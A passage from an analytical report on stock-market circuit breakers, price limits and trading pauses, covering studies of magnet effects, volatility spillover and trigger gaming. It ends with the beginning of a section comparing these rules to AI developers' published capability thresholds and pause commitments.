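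The halt of 23 June shows how easily a falling market can look like a magnet effect. The KOSPI had closed at a record 9,114.55 the day before (The Korea Times, 2026). It fell for most of the day, and Financial News' afternoon report, *KOSPI turns pale* (2026), put it down 7.44% by 2:20 p.m. The circuit breaker tripped thirteen minutes later. The Asia Business Daily's *'Black Tuesday'* gives the final fall as 9.99%.

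At 2:20 p.m. the index was 51 points, or about 0.6%, above the trigger. In the random-walk model, with a standard deviation of 3% over a full trading day, the index has about a 27% chance of falling that far within 13 minutes. With a standard deviation of 5%, which is more plausible on such a day, the chance is about 50%. The model can therefore explain the last part of the fall without a magnet effect.

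Selling by leveraged funds is a rival explanation for the run of halts. Financial News notes that five of the seven came after the end of May, when funds tied to two large chipmakers, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, began trading. These funds multiply the daily gains and losses on the chipmakers' shares, and they have to sell after a fall whether or not the market has a breaker. Suppose a fund holds $100 of its investors' money and promises double the daily return on a stock, so it has $200 of exposure to that stock. If the stock falls 10%, the fund loses $20, which leaves it with $80 of investors' money and $180 of exposure. It must then sell $20 of that exposure to get back to double, or $160.

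Korean commentators have made a magnet-effect argument about a related device, the sidecar. When KOSPI 200 futures stay at least 5% above or below the previous close for a minute, the exchange suspends computerized program orders in that direction for five minutes, while other trading continues. Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, reports critics' concern that investors may rush to place orders before a suspension and so trigger it. Others told Lee that prices were simply correcting after a long rise.

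*Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026) counted 49 KOSPI sidecars by 23 September, against 26 in all of 2008, the previous peak. The increase is little evidence of a magnet effect, because a fixed 5% trigger will trip more often whenever markets become more volatile. But researchers could still learn from the 49 events, particularly by comparing them with days when futures moved almost 5% and stopped.

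*The Ex-ante Effects of Circuit Breakers* (Kim, 2026), a master's thesis at KAIST, a Korean university, comes closest to a proper test. It covers August 2015 to May 2025, so it doesn't include the 2026 halts, whose causes apparently remain untested. Kim used minute-by-minute prices of futures on the KOSPI 200 and on the KOSDAQ 150, which tracks Korea's second, less liquid stock market. As either future approached its trigger, volatility rose and further falls became more likely. In KOSDAQ futures, the change was especially sharp within 1% of the trigger, and price jumps also became more likely.

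Kim had no market without the rule to compare against. The futures also have their own price limits at 8%, 15% and 20%, so traders may have been reacting to those as well as to the stock market's breaker.

### Why the findings differ

The length of the halt is a possible explanation, since both main theories imply that a longer halt should create a stronger pull. The evidence mostly fits. Clapham found no pull toward interruptions that last a few minutes, while Xiang and Lu found a stronger pull toward the limit that closed China's market for the day than toward the one that triggered a 15-minute halt.

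Xiang and Lu's comparison comes closest to directly testing the effect of a halt's length, but the market always reached the 7% limit after a halt at 5%. By then, traders had already seen the breaker work and were probably more frightened, which could explain the stronger pull toward 7%. If length is the cause, it matters a great deal for AI pauses, which have no fixed end.

Chen favors tightness as the explanation. He told Vereckey that regulators should set a limit relative to normal volatility, and that China needed a wider one than the United States. This is plausible, but researchers have hardly tested it. Wan and colleagues found similar results for ordinary Chinese shares, which had a 10% limit, and shares under special treatment, which had a 5% limit. But their measure mostly picks up ordinary price bounces, so the comparison cannot settle the question. Hautsch and Horvath found that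 the most volatile fifth of stocks had about twice as many pauses as other stocks, but volatile stocks would hit their limits more often even if traders ignored the rule.

A small gap between two limits may also matter, because after the first halt traders know that a modest further fall will stop the market again, perhaps for the rest of the day.

| Episode | First trigger | Second trigger | Gap | Did the index reach the second trigger? |
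|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 27 October 1997 | 4.5% | 7.1% | 2.6 points | Yes |
| China, 4 and 7 January 2016 | 5% | 7% | 2 points | Yes, on both days |
| United States, four days in March 2020 | 7% | 13% | 6 points | No |
| South Korea, 23 June 2026 | 8% | 15% | 7 points | No |

This pattern would be expected even without a magnet effect, because a falling index is more likely to drop another two points than another six. A better test would compare how fast prices fell after reopening with how fast they fell after similar declines when there was no second limit. Chinese prices from 2015 provide the data for declines without a second limit, and they suggest that the gap between the limits may have mattered, but the data on declines after reopening cover only two days.

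Differences between investors could explain some of the rest. Subrahmanyam's 1997 model predicts that well-informed traders will hold back, so the pull should be weaker in markets with more of them. Kim estimated the share of informed trading in each year and found a weaker pull in years when the share was higher. But KOSDAQ futures had both more informed trading and a stronger pull than KOSPI futures, and Kim suspects that poor liquidity matters more. Xiang and Lu likewise found a stronger pull for less liquid stocks in China.

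Wan and colleagues credit professional and institutional investors with calming prices near the limit, but they inferred who was trading from the size of the orders, reasoning that ordinary investors could not afford the large ones.

The magnet effect may also be weaker when traders have a close substitute, as they often do for futures, because being shut out of one market then matters less. Arak and Cook (1997) studied US Treasury bond futures on mornings after a large overnight price change. Sifat and Mohamad report that prices tended to move slightly away from the limit. Early studies of Japanese stock-index futures and US agricultural futures also found no magnet effect, although later work on pork bellies and oats did. These studies don't isolate the effect of having a substitute, because futures differ from shares in other ways.

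The last factor that might matter is whether traders know how close the trigger is. Clapham can test this directly because his sample includes interruptions with published thresholds and others whose thresholds the exchange kept secret. If traders were reacting to the trigger, they should have behaved differently when they knew the threshold, but they slowed down in both cases. They may have guessed the secret thresholds well enough from past interruptions. Or trading may slow toward the end of a sharp price move whether or not a halt is coming. In that case, the calm Clapham found is still good evidence against a magnet effect, but it does little to show that the rule made anyone hold back.

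## What halts move to later hours and other markets

Even if traders don't rush to trade before a halt, the halt may only postpone price swings. Hautsch and Horvath trace this objection to the economist Eugene Fama, who made it soon after the 1987 crash. Price swings that a halt delays or moves to another market, instead of removing, are called volatility spillover.

### Spillover, delay and interference

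Kim and Rhee (1997), in *Price Limit Performance*, distinguish spillover over time from two other problems caused by restricting trade. Delayed price discovery means the price reaches its new level later than it otherwise would. Trading interference means people cannot make the trades they want, so their orders pile up and they trade later or not at all.

Suppose a share closes at $100 on Friday, and weekend news makes it worth $85. Without a price limit, it falls to $85 on Monday and stays there. With a 10% daily limit, the price stops at $90 on Monday, with plenty of sellers and no buyers, and reaches $85 on Tuesday. The limit delays the full price change by a day and makes people who wanted to sell on Monday wait. It also creates a 5.6% fall on Tuesday, which a researcher would record as volatility spillover.

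Here the delay alone causes the spillover. But if traders came back on Tuesday unsure what the share was worth, the price might swing between $80 and $90 before settling, and the limit would have added turbulence as well as postponing it. The direction of the price helps to tell these cases apart, because a price that was only delayed keeps moving the way it was already going, while added turbulence pushes it both up and down.

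Volatility can rise after a halt even when total volatility falls. Suppose a $100 share would fall to $85 on Monday, but a 10% daily price limit stops it at $90 and it falls the other $5 on Tuesday. The shareholder loses $15 with or without the limit. Researchers often measure a day's volatility by squaring the percentage price change. By that measure, volatility is 225 on Monday and 0 on Tuesday without the limit, and 100 and 31 with it. A study of the days after limit hits would show that volatility had risen, even though the limit reduced the two-day total from 225 to 131.

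### Daily price limits in Tokyo

Kim and Rhee studied daily price limits on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 1989 to 1992. They compared shares that hit their limits with near-misses, shares that moved at least 80% or 90% of the way to the limit without reaching it. If the limit was 100 yen, a share that fell 100 yen counted as a hit and one that fell 92 yen as a near-miss. Comparing the hits with all other shares would have shown little, because shares that hit their limits are having an unusually bad or good day.

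Shares that hit the price limit were more volatile over the following days than shares that almost hit it. Kim and Rhee also found evidence that the limits delayed price discovery and interfered with trading, and concluded that price limits may be ineffective.

Shares that almost reach the limit are a better comparison, but they still differ from shares that hit it. If a share rises 92 yen, its news was worth 92 yen, while a share stopped at the 100-yen limit may have had news worth 250 yen. Bigger news would probably make the following days more volatile even without a limit.

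Another difference, according to *Price limits and volatility* (Deb, Kalev and Marisetty, 2017), is that volatility fades more slowly in shares that often hit their limits. An earlier version, *Volatility and Daily Price Limits*, measures this with a persistence figure, where 1 would mean that a burst of volatility never fades. The figure was above 0.95 for shares that often hit their limits and around 0.86 for the others. At 0.95, about 77% of the extra variance (the square of the standard deviation) remains after five trading days, compared with 47% at 0.86. The same shock would therefore leave the shares that often hit their limits more volatile than the others a week later, even if Tokyo had no price limits.

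To correct for this, Deb and colleagues estimated each share's chance of hitting a limit from company characteristics such as size, turnover and risk, then matched each share that hit one with the near-miss whose estimated chance was closest. Using 6,176 limit hits from 2001 to 2005, they still found spillover after rises. Shares that hit the upper limit were more volatile than the 90% group on the first, second and fourth days afterwards. After falls to the lower limit, the difference almost disappeared.

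This matching makes the companies more alike, but their news can still differ. The resulting bias should make spillover look larger, so it can't explain why Deb and colleagues found so little spillover after price falls. But they also left out limit hits on consecutive days, which probably makes spillover look smaller.

Ding's *Price Limits Are Not Always Bad* (2006), a master's thesis on Tokyo shares from 1996 to 2005, gives another reason for doubt. Volatility also spilled over when prices came close to their limits without reaching them, so the limits cannot be the only cause. The evidence that limits delay price changes was stronger, because prices more often continued in the same direction after a limit hit, especially after rises.

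Ding also credits the limits with reducing order imbalance, the gap between buying and selling, but the thesis's own comparison doesn't support this. After price rises, eager buyers' share of trading fell by about 14% when the price had hit the limit, but by 19% when it had come close without reaching it.

### Halts and pauses in single stocks

For each halt, Lee, Ready and Seguin (1994), in *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts*, looked for a "pseudohalt", a period when the same stock kept trading, matched on time of day, length and how far the stock had moved relative to the market. For example, if a stock stopped trading for an hour one morning after falling 4% more than the market, a good match would be an hour on another morning when it moved about as much but kept trading.

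On the first full trading day after a halt, volume was 230% higher than after a pseudohalt, and volatility was 50% to 115% higher. Volume stayed high into the third day, but the extra volatility faded within hours.

Exchange officials called these New York halts at their own discretion, without an automatic trigger. They often did so because important news was coming, so a halted stock could easily have been in more trouble than a stock with the same price move that kept trading. Lee and colleagues tried to account for this by measuring media coverage, which explained part of the difference, but a separate effect of the halt remained. Officials may still have known things that newspapers did not report.

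Routine halts help separate the effect of stopping trade from the effect of the problem that prompted the stop. *Short-term Market Reaction after Trading Halts in Chinese Stock Market* (Xu, Zhang and Liu, 2013) includes 573 one-day halts in Shanghai for shareholder meetings. When these shares reopened, price swings were unusually large for that time of day, but they soon shrank. The increase was much smaller than after 24 halts for abnormal price moves. Some of the volatility at reopening therefore seems to come from the halt itself, though the meetings may also have produced news.

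The best-known evidence on automatic pauses comes from Hautsch and Horvath, who compared NASDAQ pauses with 1,755 sharp price moves in the same stocks before the rule, from January 2009 to May 2010. Only 195 pauses had enough trading before and after to analyze. They measured how much volatility had changed since an hour before each event, then subtracted the change around the earlier moves from the change around the pauses.

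Hautsch and Horvath found that volatility after a trading pause was about twice as high as after a similar price move without one, and it stayed high for about half an hour. The gap between buying and selling prices was about 20% wider for the next hour. They conclude that pauses postpone volatility rather than reduce it.

Using the same stocks removes many differences between companies, and average volatility, volume and trading costs were similar in the two periods. But computer trading may have changed in the meantime. In the 2017 version of the study, Hautsch and Horvath matched events by stock and direction, but not by size. Until 2013 a pause required a move of more than 10% within five minutes, while the comparison group includes any move above 5%. Many of the pauses therefore followed larger shocks than the events they were compared with, which could make the aftermath look worse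 even if the pause had no effect.

Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, use a quirk of the Tokyo exchange's rules instead of comparing two periods. Besides its daily limits, the exchange briefly pauses trading in a share when it would trade too far from its last price. The exchange sets that distance in yen. If the distance is 30 yen, a share priced at 1,050 yen pauses after a 2.9% move, and one at 1,450 yen pauses after a 2.1% move. The second share is more likely to pause for a reason that has little to do with its news.

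Kasahara and Yamada used this difference to estimate the effect of a pause in the 500 most valuable listed companies from 2014 to 2021. In a simple comparison, shares were more volatile after a pause. But once they accounted for troubled shares pausing more often, they found that a pause reduced volatility over the next half hour by about 31%. The reduction shrank to about 10% in a half-hour window starting 90 minutes after trading began, but volatility did not rebound later. This suggests that the pauses removed some volatility instead of moving it to later hours.

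This is the strongest of these designs, but its result applies to mild events. Nearly all the pauses came at the morning opening, and half ended within three minutes. The method also relies on shares for which a slightly wider limit would have prevented the pause. A share that was falling sharply would have paused under any of these limits, so it contributes little to the estimate. The NASDAQ pauses required much larger price moves, so both results may be right.

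The Tokyo and NASDAQ studies also leave out many cases of repeated halts. Hautsch and Horvath dropped pauses less than two hours from the next one, and Kasahara and Yamada dropped shares that paused again within the half hour. This keeps the effects of two halts from overlapping, but it also removes any case where a halt delays so much selling that the stock soon halts again. The worst spillovers may therefore be missing from both studies.

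### Market-wide halts in March 2020

When the whole US market halts, no US stock keeps trading to serve as a comparison. In *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, Li and Yao compared changes in trading around the four US halts of March 2020 with changes in a control group. Volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after the market reopened. Trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. Li and Yao conclude that the halts helped stabilize the market, despite making conditions worse at first.

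The buying is encouraging, because Greenwald and Stein's case for halts depends on bringing hesitant buyers back. But investors often look for bargains after a steep fall, so they might have bought without a halt, and four days in one crisis provide little evidence either way.

Lin, Perez and Speth (2022) reported more favorable results in *Circuit breakers and market quality*, the exchange association's analysis of the same days. They found that after trading resumed, prices steadied, selling pressure eased and trading became cheaper. The results may differ partly because of timing, since the increase in trading costs that Li and Yao found came immediately after reopening.

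According to the New York exchange's account, which Kodres quotes, the market stayed near the 7% trigger for most of the remaining session on three of the four days. On 16 March it stayed there until noon, and then the day's loss grew to almost twice that size. A 15-minute halt could hardly have caused selling that came hours later, but it did not prevent that selling either.

### When one market stops and another stays open

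A halt in one market can also send traders to another, as in Subrahmanyam's two-market model. For example, a fund that cannot sell the shares it holds can sell index futures instead.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 shows how closely such markets are linked. According to Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world’s stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020), a mutual fund used an automated program to sell $4.1 billion of S&P 500 futures in 20 minutes. The market-wide breaker did not trip, because it then required a 10% fall in the Dow. The futures exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and futures prices then began to recover. The stock exchanges had no matching pause, and many shares kept falling for several minutes.

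The futures pause probably did not cause those falls, since shares were already dropping before it began. But it calmed only the futures market, not the stock market. Regulators responded by introducing the five-minute pauses that Hautsch and Horvath studied, which stop trading in a stock on every US exchange at once.

On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused hundreds of individual stocks and exchange-traded funds (funds whose own shares trade on an exchange) while others stayed open. Each pause stopped trading in one security on every exchange, but linked securities could keep trading. Professional traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the stocks it holds by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They cannot do this safely when some of those stocks are paused and nobody knows their current price. This helps to explain why some funds traded far below the value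 of their holdings that morning.

Neither episode can show how often this happens, and the broader evidence is mixed. In Guillaumie and colleagues' European data, when a share's main exchange halted it, trading on smaller venues almost stopped instead of increasing, because investors were waiting for the main exchange to set a price. The researchers call this a "hidden" circuit breaker. It suggests that when a share trades on several venues, a halt on the most important one may largely stop trading on the others too.

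*The information content of trading halts* examines related companies' shares when one stock halted in New York. Those shares became more expensive to trade, and each trade moved their prices more, but trading volume also increased. News about one oil company, for example, is often news about its rivals, so these changes might have occurred without the halt.

Cui and Gozluklu (2016), in *Intraday rallies and crashes*, connect such spillovers to particular trading strategies. A pairs trader, for example, might own one bank's shares and bet against another's, expecting the gap between their prices to close. If trading in the first bank's shares halts, the trader can reduce the position only by trading the second bank's. The halt then creates orders in a stock that may have had no news.

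Hautsch and Horvath found that paused stocks moved less closely with the market and with their own industry after trading resumed. This is some evidence that a pause doesn't spread one stock's turbulence to others, although the average could hide strong effects on a few close substitutes.

The halts of January 2016 in China allow a comparison of two kinds of share. Chinese companies can issue A-shares, priced in yuan and held mainly by domestic investors, and B-shares, which trade in foreign currency. Both are claims on the same business, so news about the company should affect both. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, studied spillovers between the two markets on the two days the breaker tripped. They found that the halts delayed price discovery and contributed to more volatility and speculation. The paired shares make the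 delay easier to detect than in a single market, but it is hard to separate the effect of the rule from the panic of those two days.

### What gets better during a halt

The most consistent benefit of a pause is that it attracts orders against the price move. On 13 March 2020, Toyota's shares were due to open in Tokyo at 5,850 yen, 7.3% below the previous close. The exchange delayed the opening until 9:09 a.m., and orders sent during the delay raised the price to 5,926 yen, 6.1% below the previous close.

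Across all the pauses Kasahara and Yamada studied, about 14% of the initial price move had reversed by the time trading began. The reversal came mainly from new orders on the other side of the market, at prices good enough to move the opening price. Trading costs were lower after the pause. At 9 a.m., prices were less accurate for shares that paused than for other shares, but they were about as accurate by the time the paused shares opened. The pauses therefore delayed price discovery by a few minutes without lasting loss.

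Hautsch and Horvath also found that orders turned against the price move after a pause, even though volatility increased. Traders seemed to intend to trade on the orders they placed while NASDAQ trading was stopped. They eventually canceled about 70% of these orders, compared with more than 80% in normal times, but more than half stayed in place until trading resumed, so the orders gave other traders useful information about where the price was heading.

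It is less certain that pauses help when prices fall. Kasahara and Yamada found that pauses reduced volatility less after falls, in highly volatile shares, and on days of large market moves, perhaps because buyers are more reluctant to step in. On NASDAQ, prices often steadied during a pause that followed a fall, then dropped again when trading resumed. Before the rule existed, prices had usually stabilised soon after a sharp fall, so there was little for a pause to improve. By contrast, Deb and colleagues found that Tokyo's daily limits worked better for falls than for rises. But a limit that lasts until the next day gives investors much longer to find money and reconsider.

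The time available before reopening may also matter. In *Nasdaq trading halts*, Christie, Corwin and Harris (2002) studied halts for company news. When trading resumed the same day after only five minutes of quoting prices, volatility rose to more than nine times its normal level and the gap between buying and selling prices more than doubled. Trading was calmer after the halt when the stock reopened the next day.

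More time is less useful when the news is already clear. Winkelmann and Yao's *The Impact of Dynamic Circuit Breakers on Efficient Pricing and Price Discovery* examines brief halts in S&P 500 futures immediately after economic announcements. The halts delayed the move to a new price, and prices then tended to overshoot the level the news justified. Winkelmann and Yao argue that traders treated the halt as additional news.

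A halt can also have benefits that studies of prices and trading costs do not measure. Kodres notes that it gives exchanges time to process a backlog of orders. During a halt, the clearing house, which guarantees that both sides of a futures trade get paid, can also collect more money from its members. This allows the kind of solvency check that the Presidential Task Force wanted. If a halt prevents one large firm from defaulting, it may be worthwhile even if prices are just as volatile when trading resumes.

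## How traders game a price trigger

A trader who sells early for fear of a halt would be better off without the rule. Other traders plan around the rule, and some make money from it. People call this gaming, a word that covers three different strategies.

Traders can push the price to the trigger to profit from what other people do next. They can also keep the price short of the trigger by cutting back their orders. Or they can distort the reading by moving a number the rule depends on, such as yesterday's closing price, to change when the rule applies.

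A magnet effect can occur even when no trader is trying to exploit the rule. In Subrahmanyam's 1994 model, the fund sells early only to finish its trade, and it sets off the halt by accident. A shorter halt would give the fund less reason to hurry, but it wouldn't discourage a trader who profits when the price hits the limit. Both push the price toward the trigger, so to tell them apart, researchers need more than price data. They need to know who traded and what those traders did afterwards.

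### Pushing the price to the limit

*Daily Price Limits and Destructive Market Behavior* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2017) uses that information for Shenzhen, one of mainland China's two large stock exchanges. Ordinary shares there could not trade more than 10% above or below the previous day's close. When a share closes at its upper limit, investors cannot tell how much further it would have risen.

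Suppose a share closed yesterday at 10 yuan, and today's good news makes it worth 10.80. A few wealthy traders buy until the price closes at the limit of 11. Other investors assume the limit stopped the price from rising further, and the next morning they pay 11.25. The wealthy traders sell to them, and the price later drifts back toward 10.80. The traders don't need to conspire, because a big rise during the day shows all of them which share to buy.

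The researchers looked for this pattern in the exchange's account records from 2012 to 2015. They sorted individual investors into five groups by their average balance in the previous year, so the grouping did not depend on how anyone traded near a limit. Institutions formed a sixth group. The investors of most interest held more than 10 million yuan each. On an average day, about 4,000 accounts traded a given share, and 44 of them belonged to these investors.

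Ordinary Shenzhen shares closed at the upper limit 21,005 times in those four years. On the day a share did so, the large investors bought a net 0.69% of the company's tradable shares. The next day they sold a net 0.51%, or about three-quarters of that amount. Investors with less than 5 million yuan sold on the first day and bought on the second. Chinese rules do not let people sell shares on the day they buy them, so the second day was the large investors' first chance to sell what they had bought.

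Their timing was good. After a close at the upper limit, shares opened 2.44% higher the next morning on average, relative to similar companies. Shares that rose 9% to 10% without reaching the limit opened 0.51% lower. The gain after a close at the limit peaked at 2.59% on the second day. Within 120 trading days, the shares had lost all of that gain and a further 1.2%.

The higher opening price is weak evidence of pushing, since a limit also delays the price's response to big news. The later fall is better evidence, because delayed good news should leave a share permanently higher. The fall was also larger when large investors had bought more. The estimates link an average level of buying by these investors to 2.27 percentage points of later decline. On ordinary days, the same group's purchases predicted further gains, so these investors were not simply bad at choosing shares.

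A rival explanation is that large investors buy ahead of people who chase any rising share, whether or not it has a limit. To test this, Chen, Gao and colleagues looked at 119 companies that the exchange moved from a 10% limit to a 5% limit. The lower limit came with "special treatment" status, which Chinese exchanges gave mainly to companies that had lost money two years running. Investors could predict the change two or three months ahead from the companies' published results, so they learned little from the switch itself.

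| | Before the switch, on days with a rise above 5% | After the switch, on days when the share hit its 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Large investors' net trading that day | Bought 0.11% of tradable shares | Bought 0.15% |
| Their net trading the next day | Bought slightly more | Sold 0.05% |

The change from buying to selling on the second day is the best evidence that the limit itself attracts this strategy. Prices also fit this explanation. Compared with before the switch, shares opened 1.6 percentage points higher the morning after such a day and fell 17.4 points more between the 11th and 120th days.

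That last figure looks too large to be explained by investors buying 0.15% of the shares alone, so other things probably contributed. Exchanges usually made the switch in March or April, so the days before and after it come from different seasons, and a few unusual springs could distort a four-year average. The large investors also resold only a third of what they had bought, a much smaller fraction than with ordinary shares.

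The researchers also found that days with gains above 4% became more common after the switch, and took this as a sign that the tighter limit made large price moves more frequent. But a tighter limit would make such days more common even if no traders pushed prices toward it. News that raises a stock's value by 10% produces one large daily gain under a 10% limit, but two under a 5% limit, of 5% and about 4.8%.

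On 6 July 2026 the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges raised the limit for these shares on their main boards from 5% to 10%, according to a notice from HKEX, the Hong Kong exchange operator. This allows a test in the opposite direction. If the narrower limit led large investors to push prices up to it, they should now stop buying and reselling around 5% gains.

### Regulators' cases, and the link to the magnet effect

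China's securities regulator has punished people for this strategy. *CSRC Fines Chinese Investor USD8 Million for Manipulating Stocks at 15 Firms* (Chen, 2017) describes Liao Guopei, a private investor who controlled 28 trading accounts. In October 2015, Liao drove one company's shares up to their price limit on a day when the main Shenzhen index fell 5.87%. Other investors rushed to buy the next day, and Liao sold to them for a profit of 8.15 million yuan.

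Liao did the same with 14 other companies between 2014 and 2016. Liao lost money on three of the 15, including 6.3 million yuan on one, but made 18.8 million yuan overall. Liao told the regulator that the losses showed an honest belief in the companies. The regulator disagreed and penalized Liao 54.33 million yuan.

The practice has continued. The *China Securities Journal* report *证监会：依法从严打击违法违规行为* (昝, 2026) lists the regulator's main cases of 2025. In one, the regulator took 284 million yuan in fines and profits from a trader surnamed He for "sealing the limit-up", the Chinese term for buying enough of a share to hold it at its upper price limit.

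Chen, Gao and colleagues (2017), in *Daily Price Limits and the Magnet Effect*, argue that prices speed up near a limit because traders push them toward it. That would explain why Cho and colleagues found a strong pull toward the upper limit in Taiwan and only a weak one toward the lower. To profit from pushing a price down, a trader has to sell borrowed shares and buy them back later, which was difficult and expensive in China. When a price hit the lower limit, large investors in Shenzhen sold that day and sold a little more the next day, rather than buying shares back.

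But the Shenzhen figures are daily totals, so they cannot show whether large investors bought while the price was still climbing, which would speed up the rise, or only after it had reached the limit. Qi's *Effectiveness of price limits* also found no magnet effect when ChiNext, a Shenzhen board for younger companies, widened its limit from 10% to 20% in August 2020. Some traders do push prices toward the limit, but this may account for too few limit hits to explain how prices usually behave near one.

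### Staying just short of a halt

The theory that informed investors place smaller orders to avoid tripping the circuit breaker themselves comes from *The ex ante effects of trade halting rules on informed trading* (Subrahmanyam, 1997).

In a simplified example, an investor knows that a $100 share will be worth $110 once some news comes out. Every 10,000 shares in the investor's order raise the price of each share in it by $1. The most profitable order is for 50,000 shares, which cost $105 each and earn $250,000. But if the exchange halts trading before filling any order that would move the price by 4% or more, this order triggers a halt, the news comes out during it, and the investor earns nothing. An order for 39,000 shares avoids the halt and still earns about $238,000.

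The investor gives up little, but the dealers' response raises costs for small investors, whom the halt should protect. Subrahmanyam found that an exchange could lessen this problem by making the halt partly random, and so harder for informed investors to predict. Randomness does not always help, though. If the trigger in the example were equally likely to lie anywhere between 2% and 6%, the investor's best order would be about 24,000 shares, so the investor would hold back more than under the known trigger.

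Brogaard and Roshak found that informed traders seemed to hold back near the limit on US stocks, which is the closest thing to direct support for the theory. Kim found a weaker pull in years with more informed trading, which also fits the theory, although other differences between years could explain it.

The slowdowns that other researchers saw before halts could instead be simple caution. Someone who doesn't understand why a price is moving may wait, whether or not a halt is coming. The two explanations make different predictions:

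- An investor can stay just short of a trigger only by knowing roughly where it is. Clapham saw the same slowdown on European exchanges whether or not the thresholds were public, which points to caution.
- Staying short pays only if one trader's orders can set off the halt. That is possible in a single stock, but hardly anyone can move the S&P 500 by 7% alone. The calmer trading just before the US halts of March 2020 was therefore almost certainly not an attempt to avoid them.
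- If traders stay short, more price moves should end just before the trigger than chance would produce. Clapham's sample cannot show this, because it contains only moves that ended in an interruption.

The rule can also cause a slowdown that isn't an attempt to avoid it. In Hautsch and Horvath's study, some traders placed orders against the price move because they counted on the pause to protect them. These traders had no reason to keep the price away from the trigger.

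This evidence makes it plausible that large, informed traders in single stocks stay short of the trigger, but nobody has shown that this causes most of the slowdown before halts.

### Distorting the number the rule reads

Most triggers compare the current price with an earlier one, often the previous day's close. A trader who moves that close also moves the next day's limits. A share about to close at 100 yuan would have 10% limits of 90 and 110 the next day. If a burst of buying lifts the close to 102, the limits become 91.80 and 112.20. The share then can't fall to 91 the next day, even though the company is worth the same as before.

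Regulators have documented many cases of traders manipulating closing prices, but there is hardly any evidence that traders do this to move a price limit. *“投资者保护·明规则、识风险”案例* (中国证监会, 2017), an investor warning from China's securities regulator, gives an example of how little money manipulation can take. In November 2011, a trader surnamed Ren bought 450,000 shares of a company at a discount. Just before the close that day, Ren placed four buy orders totaling 63,000 shares, about three-quarters of the buying interest at the time. The price rose from 29.35 to 30 yuan in three minutes. Ren sold 500,000 shares the next day.

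At the closing price, those orders were worth about 1.9 million yuan. If the share had the ordinary 10% limit, they also raised the lowest price allowed the next day from about 26.42 to 27 yuan. But Ren wanted a better selling price, and the higher floor was a side effect.

In a similar Japanese case, the financial regulator's decision, *決定要旨* (金融庁, 2021), ordered a trader to pay 23.57 million yen for pushing up the price of a Tokyo-listed share on 17 trading days in April 2018, partly with orders timed to affect the closing price. The regulator found that the trader meant to draw other people into trading the share.

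Regulators may miss some cases, since a trader who moved a closing price to shift a limit would look much like Ren. But there is also reason to expect few cases, because moving the reference price by 2% moves the limit by only about 2%, and a trader who can do that usually has easier ways to profit. The risk would be greater if more depended on the measurement, or if the party restrained by the rule also took the measurement, as AI developers usually do.

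### What made gaming pay, and what a regulator can change

Pushing the price to the limit worked in China because everyone knew exactly where the limit was, other investors reacted to it predictably, and some traders were rich enough to move the price there. Staying just short of a trigger also requires a known trigger and a trader large enough to set it off, but it doesn't depend on how other people react. Distorting the price reading mostly requires a trader large enough to move the price at the moment the exchange records it.

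Some European trading venues keep the trigger for a halt secret, but a venue could not hide a price limit, because traders would discover it as soon as the venue refused an order.

The predictable reaction is the hardest part to change. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2015) covers Chinese shares from 2000 to 2011, before the Shenzhen study begins, and finds that 79.4% of shares that closed at the upper limit opened higher the next day. Later work by Gao, Jiang and colleagues attributes this kind of day-to-day momentum to the attention of new investors, and finds it in several emerging markets but rarely in developed ones. Pushing a price to its limit may therefore be much less profitable in New York than in Shenzhen.

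A regulator can make a limit hit less ambiguous by widening the limit, which is faster than making investors more experienced. If news justifies an 8% price move, traders have to push the share only another 2 points to reach a 10% limit. With a 20% limit, they would have to push it another 12 points, and most investors would see the price settle at its new level before it got that far.

Regulators have the most control over size. An index of 500 companies is much harder to move than one small company's shares. A closing auction, which combines many orders into one price, leaves less room for a burst of buying in the last few minutes. Exchanges can also watch for the behavior directly. Shenzhen Stock Exchange (2020) rules for ChiNext list bulk orders at the daily price limit as one of five types of abnormal trading.

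Surveillance also has limits. Liao spread the trading over 28 accounts, so the regulator had to establish who controlled them as well as what Liao intended. *操纵证券市场行为的行政监管实务解析（上）* (何, 高 and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese law firm's review of manipulation cases, reports that regulators now have detailed standards for establishing both. These standards can't help when several rich investors separately notice the same rising share and buy it, because each of them may have done nothing illegal.

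## What AI developers have promised and what became of it

Traders react to a circuit breaker because they are confident it will trip when the price reaches the limit. A capability threshold can affect AI developers similarly only if they expect it to stop their work. Developers have published thresholds since 2023, but some later loosened the promises attached to them. By December 2026, only one threshold had visibly interrupted any training.

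### The first promises to stop

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out "AI Safety Levels", groups of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. This history comes from *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organization. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

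This was an own-model trigger, but Anthropic (2026) recalled that it had expected other companies to adopt similar policies, and had planned to use the evidence from a crossed threshold to persuade rivals and governments to act as well. Anthropic had promised to stop unless certain safeguards were ready, but it had left the safeguards for the highest levels largely undefined, intending to define them later.

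OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Google DeepMind's first version left more room for choice. If a model approached a dangerous level before safeguards were ready, the company would either pause development or deployment or take other steps, such as more precise testing.

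In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to define levels of risk that they would not accept, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody had the power to enforce them.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, later compared twelve company policies. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, though the count does not measure how firm those eight were.

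### Escape clauses and precautions

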